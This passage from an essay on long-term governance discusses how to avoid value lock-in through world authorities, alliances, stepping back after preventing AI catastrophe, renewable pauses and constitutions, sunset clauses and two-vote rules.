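People who think about the very long term may therefore accept a guard that would seem too dangerous to someone planning for a century. But they can also wait. If a guard built today has a 30% chance of taking over, spending a century without one is better if the delay lowers that chance below about 23%. This arithmetic treats all closed futures as equally bad, which they aren't, and nobody knows the real figures. Still, it suggests that Hanson's argument is stronger against building a world authority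 soon than against ever building one.

Hanson may also care less than MacAskill about what such a guard would protect. A reply to him in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* suggests that the dispute is really about values, since Hanson has no strong wish to make the long-term future good by present standards. Someone who doesn't mind what competition produces has little reason to prevent that outcome at the risk of tyranny.

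Several countries can guard against lock-in together, without a single authority. As long as no country has more than half of the world's military strength, the others can together defeat any country that tries to dominate them. Schliesser, who wants longtermists to study the institutions that prevent empire, thinks a variety of values can survive without permanent war. An alliance is much less likely than a single authority to lock in its own values, because its members disagree. It is also less reliable, because its members have to notice the threat in time and each would rather leave the fighting to the others.

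### Ending the danger and stepping back

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if a small group has to prevent an AI catastrophe, it must not then decide what the future will be like. He thinks a competent worldwide collaboration should manage the arrival of advanced AI, but doubts that there will be one. As a warning against a small group deciding the future, he asks us to imagine the Romans making their morals permanent two thousand years ago. He thinks the group should make the world safe, take its time, and leave that decision to some healthy process in which people can continue to grow morally.

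He is fairly optimistic that they would do so. He argues that anyone able to solve the technical problem would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that most people would want to leave room for moral growth if they thought about it. But the people who solve a technical problem often don't control what happens to the solution.

The Roman Republic had an emergency office, the dictatorship, that nobody could hold for more than six months. For about three centuries, dictators stepped down as required. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit, and in 44 BC Caesar took it for life. The limit had worked while other Romans were strong enough to enforce it. If a group had the power to stop everyone else from building dangerous machines, there might be nobody able to enforce a limit on that power, unless the group gave up some of it in advance.

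Soares's plan also works best for a danger that comes only once. If people could build the dangerous machines again later, somebody would have to keep preventing it, and keep the power to do so. Even if the group hands over power honestly, it must choose the process that takes over. It would have to decide whether votes or arguments count, and whose, as the founders of any open constitution must.

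### Small commitments that grow

The renewable one-month pause and one-year constitution in MacAskill's essay *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* avoid the need for one big founding decision. At each renewal, people would know more about their situation and have better AI advice than anyone has now. Adopting either measure would also take much less agreement than adopting a ban lasting decades.

In a comment on the essay, Jacob Watts contrasts this with how rulers extend their power step by step. A ruler wants the same thing throughout and can use power to gain more of it, which explains why each period of rule is longer than the last. But people who are deliberating may change their minds, so a month of thought may not make them want a year of it. Watts adds that a series of ever longer constitutions looks like a gradual slide into lock-in.

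Whether a constitution that expires unless renewed is a lock-in depends on what happens when a term ends. If people could manage without it, a long run of renewals shows only that they keep choosing it. But a world that has run its armies and divided its resources under one constitution for fifty years may have nothing to put in its place. The delegates would renew it because the alternative was chaos, much as Madison feared, and the formal expiry date would do little to keep other options open. MacAskill himself warns that a few minimal norms could lead step by step to a much deeper lock-in that nobody had planned.

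The plan also has a political weakness. Another commenter notes that people who want AI to develop quickly will see a short pause as the start of a very long one. They have good reason to, since MacAskill recommends the short pause partly because it could become longer.

### Laws that expire

Jefferson's proposal that every law should lapse after 19 years is a simple example of the paradox. If the 19-year rule lapsed too, the next generation could make its laws permanent, so the rule itself would have had to be permanent to keep all other laws temporary.

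A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date. A reauthorisation clause lets the law continue past that date if the legislature, or the parties to a treaty, vote for it again. Under either clause, the law ends if people do nothing, where it would otherwise continue. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends reauthorisation for major international agreements, particularly those on the rights of digital beings and the resources of space. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about the American government, expired in 1801 under a sunset clause, so its opponents didn't need the votes to repeal it.

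Expiry dates are dangerous for safeguards. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and ran out in February 2026. Suppose a treaty against locking in any one ideology must be renewed every 25 years, and each renewal has a 99% chance of success. The treaty has a 67% chance of lasting 1,000 years and only about a 2% chance of lasting 10,000. Expiry dates therefore work well for rules that would do harm if they lasted too long, but poorly for rules that must never lapse.

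Expiry dates also work only on arrangements that depend on continued cooperation. Once settlers hold a star system that nobody can take from them, they can keep it after the treaty that let them settle expires. This is a reason to impose the temporary ban before anyone settles. Similarly, the expiry date of a government with an army of machines would have to be written into the machines' orders, so that they stood down on that day unless they received the result of a genuine vote.

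People could also make permanent decisions harder to make, without forbidding them, by requiring two votes a generation apart. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of wanting to abolish all future votes. If one vote is enough, there is a 63% chance that voting will have ended after a hundred generations. If the next generation has to confirm the decision, and its vote is independent of the first, the chance falls to about 1%. In practice the two votes would not be independent, because the winners of the first would control the schools and the police for the 25 years before the second.
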